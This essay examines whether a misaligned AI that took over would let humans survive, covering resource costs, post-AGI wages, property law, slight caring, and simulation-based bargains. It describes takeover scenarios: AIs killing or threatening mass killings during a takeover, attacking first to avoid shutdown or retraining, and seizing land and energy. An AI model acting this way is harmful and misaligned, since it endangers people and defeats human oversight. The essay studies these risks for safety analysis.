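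An impatient AI would lose far more by waiting. If it valued anything it got next year 10 per cent less than the same thing this year, putting everything off by a month would make it lose nearly 1 per cent of the total value it expected, hundreds of millions of times the loss in galaxies. Redwood Research treats this as an exception to its low estimate. It adds that most kinds of impatience would make an AI less interested in a takeover and more willing to accept a deal from people.

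### Cheaper ways to keep people

Leaving the Earth as it is would take more resources than any other way of keeping people alive. An AI could instead move them into shelters and let its industry heat and pollute the planet outside. It would then have to limit its industry only until the shelters were ready, and running them afterwards would take very little energy. Redwood Research gives no separate estimate for shelters but ranks them between preserving the Earth, which would probably take under a billionth of long-run resources, and keeping people only as software, which would take about a trillionth or possibly less.

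Keeping people as software means scanning their brains and running the scans on computers. People disagree about whether this counts as survival, and Redwood Research counts it as death for anyone who would object to it on reflection. An AI that chose this option because it takes the fewest resources might therefore believe it was keeping people alive when they would consider it killing them.

An AI that kept people alive might also have to guard against them. Christiano estimates that this would take at most a trillionth of the AI's resources. If those resources were the Sun's output, a trillionth would be 385 terawatts, or about 48 kilowatts for each person alive, nearly 500 times what a human body uses. If guarding against each person took one kilowatt, the total would be 8 terawatts.

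The table lists these costs from smallest to largest within each kind of resource. The estimates for software and for preserving the Earth are from Redwood Research.

| What the AI gives up | Amount | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for eight billion bodies | 800 gigawatts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | The Sun's output |
| Guards, at one kilowatt per person | 8 terawatts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | The Sun's output |
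| All the energy people used in 2019 | 18 terawatts | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | The Sun's output |
| Sunlight for crops that store 1 per cent of it | 80 terawatts | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | The Sun's output |
| A gap that follows the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The Sun's output |
| A permanent gap along the Earth's path | 1.6 × 10²² watts | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | The Sun's output |
| Keeping people as software | – | about 10⁻¹² | Long-run resources |
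| A month's delay | a quarter of a galaxy | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Reachable galaxies |
| A year's delay | about 3 galaxies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Reachable galaxies |
| Preserving the Earth | – | probably under 10⁻⁹ | Long-run resources |

These sums are so small that even slight caring might cover them.

### One owner or several competitors

Every share in the table is a share of resources that no AI has yet. Until an AI leaves the planet, the Earth is nearly all it has to use. Eight terawatts for guards is a trivial part of the Sun's output, but it is more than two-fifths of all the power people used in 2019.

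An AI with no rivals can ignore this. If it slows down for a month to keep people alive, the rest of the Solar System will still be there afterwards, and the AI will have lost only the quarter of a galaxy.

If an AI with rivals waits in order to spare humans, another AI may take the Solar System first. If industry doubled every month, a one-month delay would leave it half the size of a rival that didn't wait. Christiano argued that even a couple of days' extra speed could give one AI a much larger share, though it would hardly change what all the AIs together end up with. He thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Redwood Research likewise makes an exception for AIs that are racing one another and can't agree to slow down, if sparing people would take a substantial part of any one AI's resources. In the Forethought interview,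 Binder also argued that competition makes it hard for anyone to hold growth down for long.

Soares replied to Christiano that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, the low figures in the table apply almost from the start, and people's survival depends on whether that AI cares about them at all. If several AIs remain similarly powerful, even one that cares may be unable to spare the month.

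## Whether people could pay their own way

An indifferent AI would have reason to keep people alive if they produced more than they used, just as a farmer has reason to keep a cow that gives plenty of milk. A common argument that people would always have something to sell, even to AIs that were better at every job, relies on the economic principle of comparative advantage.

### Comparative advantage

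A country has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch, so Freedonia is better at both. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50.

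Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country still ends up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both gain because Freedonia can make 2.25 buns in the time it needs to make one hot dog, while Sylvania can make only 1.5. The price here is two buns per hot dog, but any price between 1.5 and 2.25 would benefit both.

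If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both, these ratios would not change, and Sylvania could gain as much from trade as before. People could likewise gain from trading with a superintelligence, but the principle only compares trading with not trading. If the Sylvanians need 40 hot dogs and 40 buns to survive and can't work longer hours, they will starve even though trade has made them better off.

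The example also assumes that Sylvania keeps its fields. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26. Freedonia would do better to seize the fields if farming them itself would save two hours. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, to whom Native Americans' land could be worth more than anything Native Americans could earn by working.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think trade could last much longer than this suggests. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers, because steering repair robots would tie up chips that could be finding primes. In return, it could give them something it has plenty of, such as energy or vaccine formulas. If it is short of energy, the arrangement fails, because a person uses more energy than a robot doing the same job. Salib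 and Goldstein accept that such an AI would seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

They add that a more capable AI might solve its energy shortage, perhaps by inventing fusion reactors, and then be short only of chips. That could happen for a time. But a chip shortage is a poor guarantee in the long run, because an AI can make more chips as long as it has energy and materials, and an AI trying to use the Sun's whole output would still be short of energy.

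### Why wages could fall below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, asks what human work would pay once AI can do all of it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Barnett defines as a technology that can replace people in every job, including physical ones. In the model, an economy's output Y depends on its technology A, its workers L, its capital K (machines, buildings and roads) and its land W:

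Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

All three exponents are positive. Doubling the workers, capital and land would double output, but nobody can make more land, so W is fixed. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output:

wage = ∂Y/∂L = a A Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ Wᶜ

Because a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so each extra worker lowers the wage. An AI that can do any job counts as a worker, and companies can add AIs as fast as they can build the hardware. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI increased the number of workers a thousandfold and nothing else changed, wages would fall by 94 per cent. If capital also grew a thousandfold, wages would only halve, and doubling the level of technology would restore them.

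In the short run, wages depend on whether capital and technology can keep up with the growing number of AIs. Barnett notes that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. Even so, he thinks new technology could plausibly keep wages high for many years after AGI arrives.

He is more pessimistic about the long run, because technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that growth must eventually slow, but it gives no reason to expect a slowdown within a century.

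The model contains a more immediate danger, which is the price of land. The rent on a unit of land is ∂Y/∂W, or cY/W, and the wage can also be written as aY/L. Dividing one by the other gives the amount of land that a wage can rent:

wage / rent = (a / c) × (W / L)

If the number of workers grows a thousandfold, a day's pay rents a thousandth as much land, however much technology and capital the economy gains. People need land to grow food, and AIs could use the same land for computers and solar panels. Better farming would help, but to make up for this, crop yields would have to rise about as fast as the number of AIs.

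In an economy without AI, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because some workers starve and the shortage of labour raises the pay of the rest. Once AIs can do every job, companies can replace the missing workers with AIs, and will keep adding more as long as each earns more than it costs to run. Wages then settle at the cost of running an AI, which could be well below the cost of keeping a person alive. If crops store 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, growing one person's food takes about 10 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels that convert a fifth of that light would produce 2 kilowatts of electricity, so a person's work would have to be worth more than the work of all the AIs that could run on 2 kilowatts. Barnett adds that an AI could be the cheaper worker even if its hardware were no more efficient than a brain, because it wouldn't get tired or lose concentration.

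In January 2025, Barnett guessed that there was roughly a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. The model contains no dates, so these odds are his own judgement. He does not predict that people will starve even if wages fall that far, because they could live on dividends, government payments or charity.

### How far other economists agree

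The economist Philip Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, finds that economic theory alone doesn't settle whether wages would rise or fall. The outcome depends largely on whether doubling all the workers and machines would double output, and on how closely machines can replace people. A perfect substitute can take a person's place at the same rate everywhere, say one robot for every two workers. Machines that are imperfect substitutes could produce everything without people, but people and machines still make each other somewhat more productive. The table gives Trammell's results for an economy with one kind of labour, one kind of capital and a very large number of machines.

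| Effect of doubling workers and machines | Imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Output doubles | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| Output more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Barnett's long-run forecast assumes perfect substitutes and a shortage of land that keeps output from doubling. Barnett wrote in a comment on Trammell's post that he and Trammell agreed about the conditions, but they seem to differ over how likely those are. Trammell points out that only a small share of output now pays for natural resources, so a shortage of land should have little effect until the economy has changed greatly.

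Trammell also describes a way for wages to fall without any shortage of land. A business can invest in tools for its workers or in machines that work alone. If the machines improve much faster than the tools, businesses will invest in machines, workers will have less equipment, and wages will fall towards zero. Wages will avoid this fall only if technology that helps people keeps improving too, although it can improve more slowly than technology that replaces them.

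Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, calculate when automation stops helping workers. They divide all work into very small tasks, of which machines can do a share Φ. Labour remains scarcer than capital, and earns more, as long as

Φ < (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

Once machines can do more than a certain share of tasks, too few are left for people alone to keep everyone busy. Some people then compete directly with machines, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. This threshold is half of all tasks if there is as much capital as labour, and about 91 per cent if there is ten times as much capital. Wages start to fall before the threshold is reached, and rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards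 they drop by about 85 per cent.

Saving and investment raise the threshold, so workers' pay depends on how fast capital grows relative to automation. Wages may rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, but they collapse, however much people save, if machines can eventually do everything. Trammell objects that nobody can say how low they would go, because Korinek and Suh's estimate depends on how they extend a model of today's economy to full automation, and equally reasonable extensions give very different wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) also finds that people could still earn an income when the economy is close to full automation if AI made their remaining work productive enough, or if capital grew fast enough.

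The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok is more optimistic in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. Workers have received 50 to 60 per cent of economic output for at least 200 years, although machines now do almost everything that people did for a living in 1800. When machines make one product cheaper, customers have more to spend on others, many of which still need workers. Tabarrok also argues that low-skilled workers have already faced competitors who were better than them at everything. Population growth, cities and global trade brought tens or hundreds of millions of people into the same labour market, many of them more skilled, yet the incomes of low-skilled workers rose.

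This history is strong evidence against the idea that each automated task permanently destroys jobs. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because all the new competitors were people who also had to earn enough to eat, and employers could never hire a worker that needed only a few watts of power. Tabarrok accepts that history doesn't guarantee higher wages, and his argument relies partly on people and AIs having different strengths.

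*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, supports that last point, but only up to a certain level of AI ability. In its model, teams of people with complementary skills can outperform an AI that is better than the average person. But a company can copy an AI's expertise for the cost of the computing, while the supply of skilled people is fixed, so AI removes the extra pay that scarce skills now earn. Jobs may disappear gradually as AIs join existing companies, or suddenly if companies staffed by AIs outcompete those staffed by people.

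People might keep some jobs even if machines could do them perfectly, because customers want a person to do the work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of a concert, where the audience pays partly for a human performer. Such demand could support many jobs in an economy where people own the AIs and spend the profits. An indifferent AI would not share this preference, so after an AI takeover the only customers for human concerts would be other humans.

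### What happened to horses

The economist Wassily Leontief used the decline of the working horse as a warning to human workers. During the nineteenth century, new machines had mostly increased the demand for horses. Railways did destroy competing coach services, and the number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

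Then engines became good enough to do nearly everything that horses did. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70 per cent from its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but cheaper feed did not save the horses, and neither did comparative advantage. If a tractor ploughs five times as much land as a horse and hauls ten times as much freight, the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer could use the horse for some of the ploughing and spend the extra tractor time on hauling. But if the extra hauling earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer will do better without the horse.

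Tabarrok expects people to do better than horses partly because people can use new tools. A farm worker who learns to drive a tractor becomes much more productive, but a horse can't drive one. This advantage is smaller with AGI, because an AI could use the same tools.

People could also vote to tax the output of machines and share out the money, or to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh calculate that if people reserved enough jobs, such as those of priests and judges, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. These policies would work only while governments could enforce them, which they could not do after an AI takeover.

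Few of the horses that tractors replaced went straight to the slaughterhouse. In 1940, American farms lost 314,000 horses and mules, and federally inspected plants slaughtered only 19,000, or 6 per cent. Many farmers kept their old animals because they were fond of them. An indifferent AI would not be fond of people, so in this respect people would be worse off than the horses were.

Horses owned nothing, so they had no income once their work was worth less than their feed. Many people own houses, land or shares, and could live on the income from them.

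### Living on property

Trammell expects that after full automation most people will live on investment income or redistribution, even if wages stay high. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights remain secure. Barnett's model partly supports this. Rents rise with output, so a family that owned enough land to feed itself could still do so even if wages fell to zero.

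People without savings or land would depend on taxes or charity, and small owners could lose land and energy to competing AIs through ordinary sales. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to produce ever-growing inequality, with most wealth going to the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated investors in AI. A small share of an enormous economy might still pay for a very comfortable life, but only if the AIs let its owners keep it.

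In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argues that people could pay their own way. People choosing a country to retire to need low prices, some company and neighbours who don't rob them. They don't need its inhabitants to share their values or want their skills. Hanson thinks people should look for the same things in a world run by far more capable AIs. If the AIs settle disputes with people under the law they use among themselves, people could live on their "retirement income".

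*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that people would do far better with an AI that wanted above all to please them than with one that merely traded with them. That is surely true, but Hanson's proposal is for a world where the AIs don't want that. The difficulty is explaining why an AI that doesn't care about people would respect their property.

### When taking pays

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the premise that a stronger party gains by taking someone's property if it is worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever the owner would have produced. People's property may meet this condition soon after AIs overtake them. The essay argues that the stronger party can still lose by taking it in a large group where nobody is stronger than everyone else combined, because the members can agree to side with whoever is attacked, and anyone who robs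 the weak would then face the majority.

A majority could decide to rob the weak together, but organising this would be risky. Its members would have to recruit one another in secret, and the rest would punish them if the plot came out. Each would also worry about the precedent, because a majority that has robbed one minority may rob another. These reasons apply to AIs as much as to people, and don't depend on sympathy for the victims.

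AIs' reasons not to rob people become much weaker if everyone can easily tell the victims from everyone else. AIs could rob all humans and treat it as a special case, with no reason to fear that other AIs would be next. Both the essay and Hanson therefore recommend mixing people and AIs as much as possible, under the same laws and institutions. But some differences would remain, since only people need farmland and breathable air. Law would also give no protection against a single AI stronger than everyone else combined.

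Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that under present law, a capable AI with its own goals expects its owners to switch it off or retrain it, so it has a reason to attack first. In their example, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

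A contract not to attack would be useless, because the winner of a war would control the courts. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one to supply computing power in return for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Both then have a reason to keep the peace, although each would still attack if it expected the other to.

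The figures are only illustrative, and the result depends on how patient the AI is. Salib and Goldstein write that an agent that values later gains less would need more trades, but this is true only up to a point. If each trade is worth 0.06 per cent less to the agent than the one before, the total never passes 5,000, however long trade continues. At one trade a day, that rate means valuing next year's gains about 20 per cent less than this year's, so a fairly patient AI would still choose trade. The bigger problem is that the incentive to trade lasts only as long as people have something worth buying, as Salib and Goldstein agree.

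There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence about groups that can hurt each other and need each other's goods, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might have nothing to fear from people or to buy from them.

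One of Salib and Goldstein's own examples shows how the powerful can gain by destroying trade. The Inquisition in Portugal concentrated on wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, took everything they owned and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese, because the Inquisition might imprison a debtor before he paid. This hurt the country, but the Inquisition kept the proceeds, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it.

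A growing AI economy would make expropriation more tempting. As rents rise, the land that feeds people becomes more valuable to AIs, while people's work becomes a smaller part of what AIs would lose by seizing the land. More capable AIs could also seize it with less risk and less damage. Salib and Goldstein suggest slowing this down by attaching duties to AIs' rights, such as a ban on improving themselves without human oversight. They also recommend better defences, so that AIs would still lose a lot by attacking people. They conclude that granting rights would make no difference if the first AI considered for them were already strong enough to defeat people easily.

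## Whether an AI might care slightly, or be paid to spare people

An AI with no use for human work and no fear of human courts might still keep people alive if it cared about them, or if somebody else paid it to. A little care or a small payment would be enough, because sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach.

### Christiano's argument from small costs

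In his 2023 reply to Soares, Christiano concluded that if an AI gains so little by killing people, an equally small preference for or against them will decide what it does. He thought the debate should be about whether an AI would have such a preference, and complained that Soares had hardly discussed it. Soares answered that his post was about an AI that doesn't care at all, and that whether a real one would care was a separate question.

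A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100. Christiano pointed out that people would pay far more than that for many things they barely care about, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He also estimated that humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to what weaker creatures want. People kill cows because they gain something by it, but many also care a little whether an actual cow gets what it wants. An AI would have to be a million times less kind than people to give less than a trillionth of its resources.

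Humans are only one example, and Yudkowsky thinks they are an unusual one. He traced human kindness to about ten accidents of human history, including the need to trade favours and the habit of understanding other people through empathy. Christiano replied that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke. If ten unrelated things each made people a little kinder, a different set would probably do the same for another kind of mind.

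He suggested a few reasons an AI might care slightly about people. Developers train models to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the models for being kind to users, or at least for appearing so. Training also puts almost no pressure on an AI to lose a very small amount of kindness, because so little kindness hardly interferes with anything else. And the messier an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that a trillionth of them favour people.

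Christiano conceded one important difference between human evolution and AI training. Evolution made people kind before they were clever enough to work out exactly when kindness would benefit them, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness is a serious handicap in enough of that training, the AI will eventually lose it.

The argument works well against anyone who is nearly certain that an AI would be completely indifferent, but it is less useful for estimating the probability that an AI would care slightly. Christiano could see that probability being as low as 50 per cent, but not 10 per cent, and he offered no calculation for either figure.

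### How the preference is built

Two AIs could both care slightly about people and treat them very differently. Suppose an AI divides R units of resources between its own projects, which get a, and people, who get h. One possible set of preferences is

U = (1 − w) log a + w log h

where w is a small number. With logarithms, an agent divides its resources in proportion to the weights, so h = wR and the AI spends the share w on people. If w is a trillionth, people get at least a billion stars, though even that would pay for only about two days' delay in the AI's industrial expansion.

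Now suppose the preferences are

U = a + wh

Each unit of resources the AI spends on its own projects adds 1 to its utility, and each unit it spends on people adds w. If w is less than 1, the AI spends nothing on people, even if w is 0.99 and it values helping them almost as much as its own projects.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than filling 1 per cent of the basket with apples. Greenblatt replied that he would call this a slight preference, and that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up something like a billionth of one's resources, however large they turned out to be. He thought such caring was fairly natural. The commenter thought it was natural in people but a poor guess about AIs trained by reward. They agreed that an AI that cares only how the matter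 in the universe ends up arranged would not keep people, because it could always arrange their atoms into something it liked better.

A third possibility is a capped wish. The AI wants people to go on living, but gains nothing by giving them more than they need. Suppose its utility is log a, plus a small bonus v if people live, and keeping them alive takes c units. Sparing them lowers log a by about c/R, so the AI spares them if

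v > c/R, or equivalently R > c/v

However small v is, an AI that is rich enough will pay fixed costs such as food and shelters. But delay takes a fraction of everything within reach, so the AI never becomes rich enough for that cost to stop mattering.

It also fails if each extra star is worth as much to the AI as the last. A reader of the notes from Redwood Research imagined an AI that loses 1 point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it uses. It would give up as many as eight million stars to keep eight billion people alive, so it would readily give up the whole Solar System. But so many stars become unreachable each year that it would accept a delay of at most 23 minutes to save everyone. It would need a way of saving people that hardly slowed it down, such as moving them into shelters very quickly.

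Nobody knows which of these forms training would produce. Christiano's comparison with people supports the first or the third, because even fairly calculating people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy.

### Caring in the wrong way

Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving people what they wanted, in exactly the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He called this trait "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" brought in too many human assumptions. He doubted that an AI would give people what they wanted in the right way. It might grant every wish without guidance, and only the most careful people would come through alive and well. Or it might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, and it isn't obvious that this would include letting the baby grow up.

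He also doubted that people have the trait themselves. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but he would rather spend it on helping fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. He thought that people who help weaker creatures tend to improve them according to human ideas, and that an AI would improve people according to its own.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book, that an AI's preferences would alter one another. Many people want to preserve nature, but given the power, they would probably do something about larvae that eat their way through living animals. An AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise want to edit them first.

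Even an AI with a clear wish for "free people getting what they want" would have to decide what that meant. It might grant any wish within an energy budget, including a wish for the end of humanity. It might satisfy people's spite as faithfully as their love, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. If it counted nearly all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Or it might copy everyone's brain into a simulated world and leave them there, where the first person to master the controls could rule the rest indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI would not pick up such a wish at all, and they don't predict any of these outcomes. They think caring a little about every idea one comes across is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure.

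Christiano answered by asking how people would treat a weaker species that could talk. If its members objected strongly to the help they were getting, most people would try something else or leave them alone. Respecting what others want usually includes respecting their wish to run their own lives. An AI would need to understand human welfare very well to give people the best possible future, but much less well to avoid doing something they considered as bad as murder.

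Christiano has the stronger argument on the narrower question of survival. In most of the futures on the list, people are alive but badly off. Only the unguarded wish clearly ends in extinction, and an AI that wanted people to get what they want would have an obvious reason to refuse it. The list is much better evidence that slight caring would not give people a good life than that it would not keep them alive. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people and warp them instead of killing them. This narrows the disagreement less than it seems to, because Greenblatt counts a person as dead if an AI has changed them beyond recognition without their consent.

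### Payment from outside

The indifference claim assumes that nobody pays the AI enough to leave people alone. People might have nothing to offer a superintelligence, but somebody else might be able to pay it to spare them.

One possible buyer is an alien civilisation that the AI meets as it spreads through space. Some aliens might feel sorry for the species that built the AI and pay to have that species back. An AI that expected such buyers could scan people's brains before killing them, and store the scans for sale. Soares thought this quite plausible, but pointed out that most people would call it death. Buyers who cared about bodily survival would have to persuade the AI to keep some people alive.

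Other proposals rely on acausal trade, which is trade between parties who cannot communicate but can predict each other. For example, two farmers on separate islands, with no boat or radio, might each find the other's lost goat. Each knows the other well enough to predict what he will do. If each farmer feeds the goat he found only because he predicts that the other is doing the same, both goats live. In these proposals, one party is an AI that has taken over. The other is a human civilisation that kept control of its AI, either very far away or, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, in another branch of reality. That civilisation uses some of its resources for the goals of the AI that took over, and that AI spares the people in its power.

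In reply to such hopes, Soares argues that an AI that wants paperclips will cooperate only when that gets it more paperclips. He imagines people who have locked such an AI in a computer and offer to release it if it gives them half the universe. If they can't tell whether it will keep the bargain, they will release honest and dishonest AIs alike, and a dishonest one will end up with twice as many paperclips because it keeps the whole universe. If they understood minds well enough to tell, they could probably build an aligned AI and wouldn't need the bargain.

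He also considered a plan in which people use their half of the universe to run simulations of the AI, and reward the simulated copies for being generous. The AI would then be unsure whether it was the original or a copy. But if it gave away half the universe and people gave back 1 per cent, it would have 0.51 of a universe of paperclips, compared with a whole universe if it kept everything.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, agrees that those plans fail and proposes one that avoids both problems. Under this plan, people who succeeded at alignment, and so have resources of their own, offer the AI more than they ask for in return. They run many simulations of civilisations about to build a powerful AI, detailed enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over. An AI that spares the simulated people gets ten real planets, while one that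 harms them can expect at most a computer to run on.

An AI that takes over in the real world then can't be sure that it isn't in one of these tests. Suppose it thinks the probability of a test is p. Sparing people costs it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is a test, so it should spare them when

10p > 1 − p

or when p is more than 1/11, about 9 per cent. The AI doesn't need to care about people at all. It also has to bind itself early, by changing its own code so that it will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years. If it waits until it is clever enough to detect a simulation, it fails the test.

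Soares objected that the successful humans might be too few to pay. Somebody who gives alignment a 20 per cent chance is expressing uncertainty about the world, and this doesn't mean that people succeed in 20 per cent of the branches that start from the present. The outcome may already be almost fixed, one way or the other. The effect on the price is easy to work out if the AI values all resources equally. Suppose people succeed in a fraction q of worlds, and sparing them takes a fraction c of the AI's resources in each of the others. The successful humans must then give up a fraction of their own resources of at least

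f = c(1 − q)/q

A month's delay makes c about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. If people succeed in a tenth of worlds, they need to hand over only about one part in seven billion of what they have. If they succeed in one world in a billion, they need to hand over 1.5 per cent. Soares suggested that success might be as unlikely as 75 coins all landing heads, about one chance in 4 × 10²², in which case even everything they have would not be enough.

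Matolcsi thought this figure was far too low, and argued that Soares could hardly believe it and still think alignment work was worthwhile. If random events over a few years can change who falls ill or how much research gets done, they can also change the outcome by much more than one part in 4 × 10²². Soares agreed that chance had more influence over longer periods, since going back fifty years would change who was born. But he maintained that people in worlds that diverged that long ago would have many other doomed civilisations to rescue, and less reason to choose this one.

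The two then discussed a bet, and Soares conceded part of his argument. He had argued that distant rescuers could not aim their payments at real civilisations, because they would have to guess among vastly more imaginary ones. He now accepted that they could wait until a real species in their own territory was about to launch a dangerous AI, and use that species as their example. But he thought these rescuers would not need to use a simulation, because they could buy the species from the AI, which would turn the plan back into a sale to local aliens. He expected such buyers to follow their own whims more often than any agreement, so people's future would probably be strange rather than pleasant.

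Other commenters doubted that the successful humans would pay. They would be safe by then, and might feel no more bound by the promise than an adult feels by a childhood vow to spend all future earnings on comic books. Matolcsi hoped that at least a few people would feel bound by it, which would be enough if the price was low. An AI might also dismiss the idea of simulations, or decide that there were too many possible simulators with conflicting wishes for it to please any of them.

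The plan shows that even an indifferent AI could have a reason to spare people, which weakens any claim that such an AI would certainly kill everyone. But it is a poor thing to rely on, because it works only if the AI reasons in a particular way about beings it has never observed, and if those beings want what present-day people hope they would want.

### When slight caring is not enough

Slight caring would protect people least during the takeover. If an AI values human survival at a billionth of everything it could gain, it will kill everyone whenever doing so raises its chance of success by more than about a billionth. Weaker AIs are more dangerous in this respect because they have more to fear from people. Christiano mentioned that they might threaten mass killings to make governments back down, and then carry out the threats.

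Killing people doesn't always help an AI, however. Greenblatt notes that an AI might want human allies for a time. In the discussion, he argued that a massacre would provoke resistance, and that the AI could often gain power more safely by waiting. He pointed out that human coups are often bloodless. His critics replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, and an AI would not need one.

An AI might also care slightly about people but never act on it. People and organisations are very bad at small tasks unrelated to their main work. Someone may sincerely want to send a few pounds to a distant charity and still not have done it ten years later. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion would probably be better organised, but he doesn't rule out this kind of neglect.

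Even if an AI cared slightly about people, another equally slight preference could lead it to kill them. An AI might want the Earth in particular to become a giant data centre, or it might dislike people. Greenblatt thinks training could produce some kind of strong preference about humans, because they are so prominent in the training data, though he considers an active wish to kill them unlikely.

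An AI that is impatient or competing with rivals might be unwilling to accept even a short delay to spare people. An AI that cared just enough to put people in shelters might still ruin the Earth.

### How many people would die

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think these possibilities change the main forecast. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend's life but leave them paralysed, but nobody would include that possibility in the warning.

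Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. He thought complete indifference was a less likely cause of those deaths than war between AIs, killing during the takeover, or preferences that conflicted with human survival. He was still worried when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. He wrote in a statement, reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), that "most people could die" if humans permanently lose control of a superintelligence.

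The most detailed estimate comes from Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research, which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. All his figures are conditional on misaligned AIs having taken over.

He begins with deaths caused by industrial expansion. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because somebody pays them. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive isn't enough. The chance that the motive exists and is sufficient is therefore

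0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about 70 per cent. There is also a chance, perhaps 30 per cent, that the AIs have a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of their resources. That would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20 per cent to 15. The AIs might also not want rapid expansion at all, which helps a little more. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. On average, about 30 per cent of people die from this cause.

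Next he considers AIs that actively want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. He gives this an 8 per cent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction.

The last cause is the takeover itself, including earlier failed attempts. If industry doesn't wipe people out, he expects the takeover to kill about 25 per cent of them on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

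The three chances of extinction add up to slightly less than 25 per cent, and Greenblatt rounds to that figure. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die from all causes together. The average share of people killed is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half.

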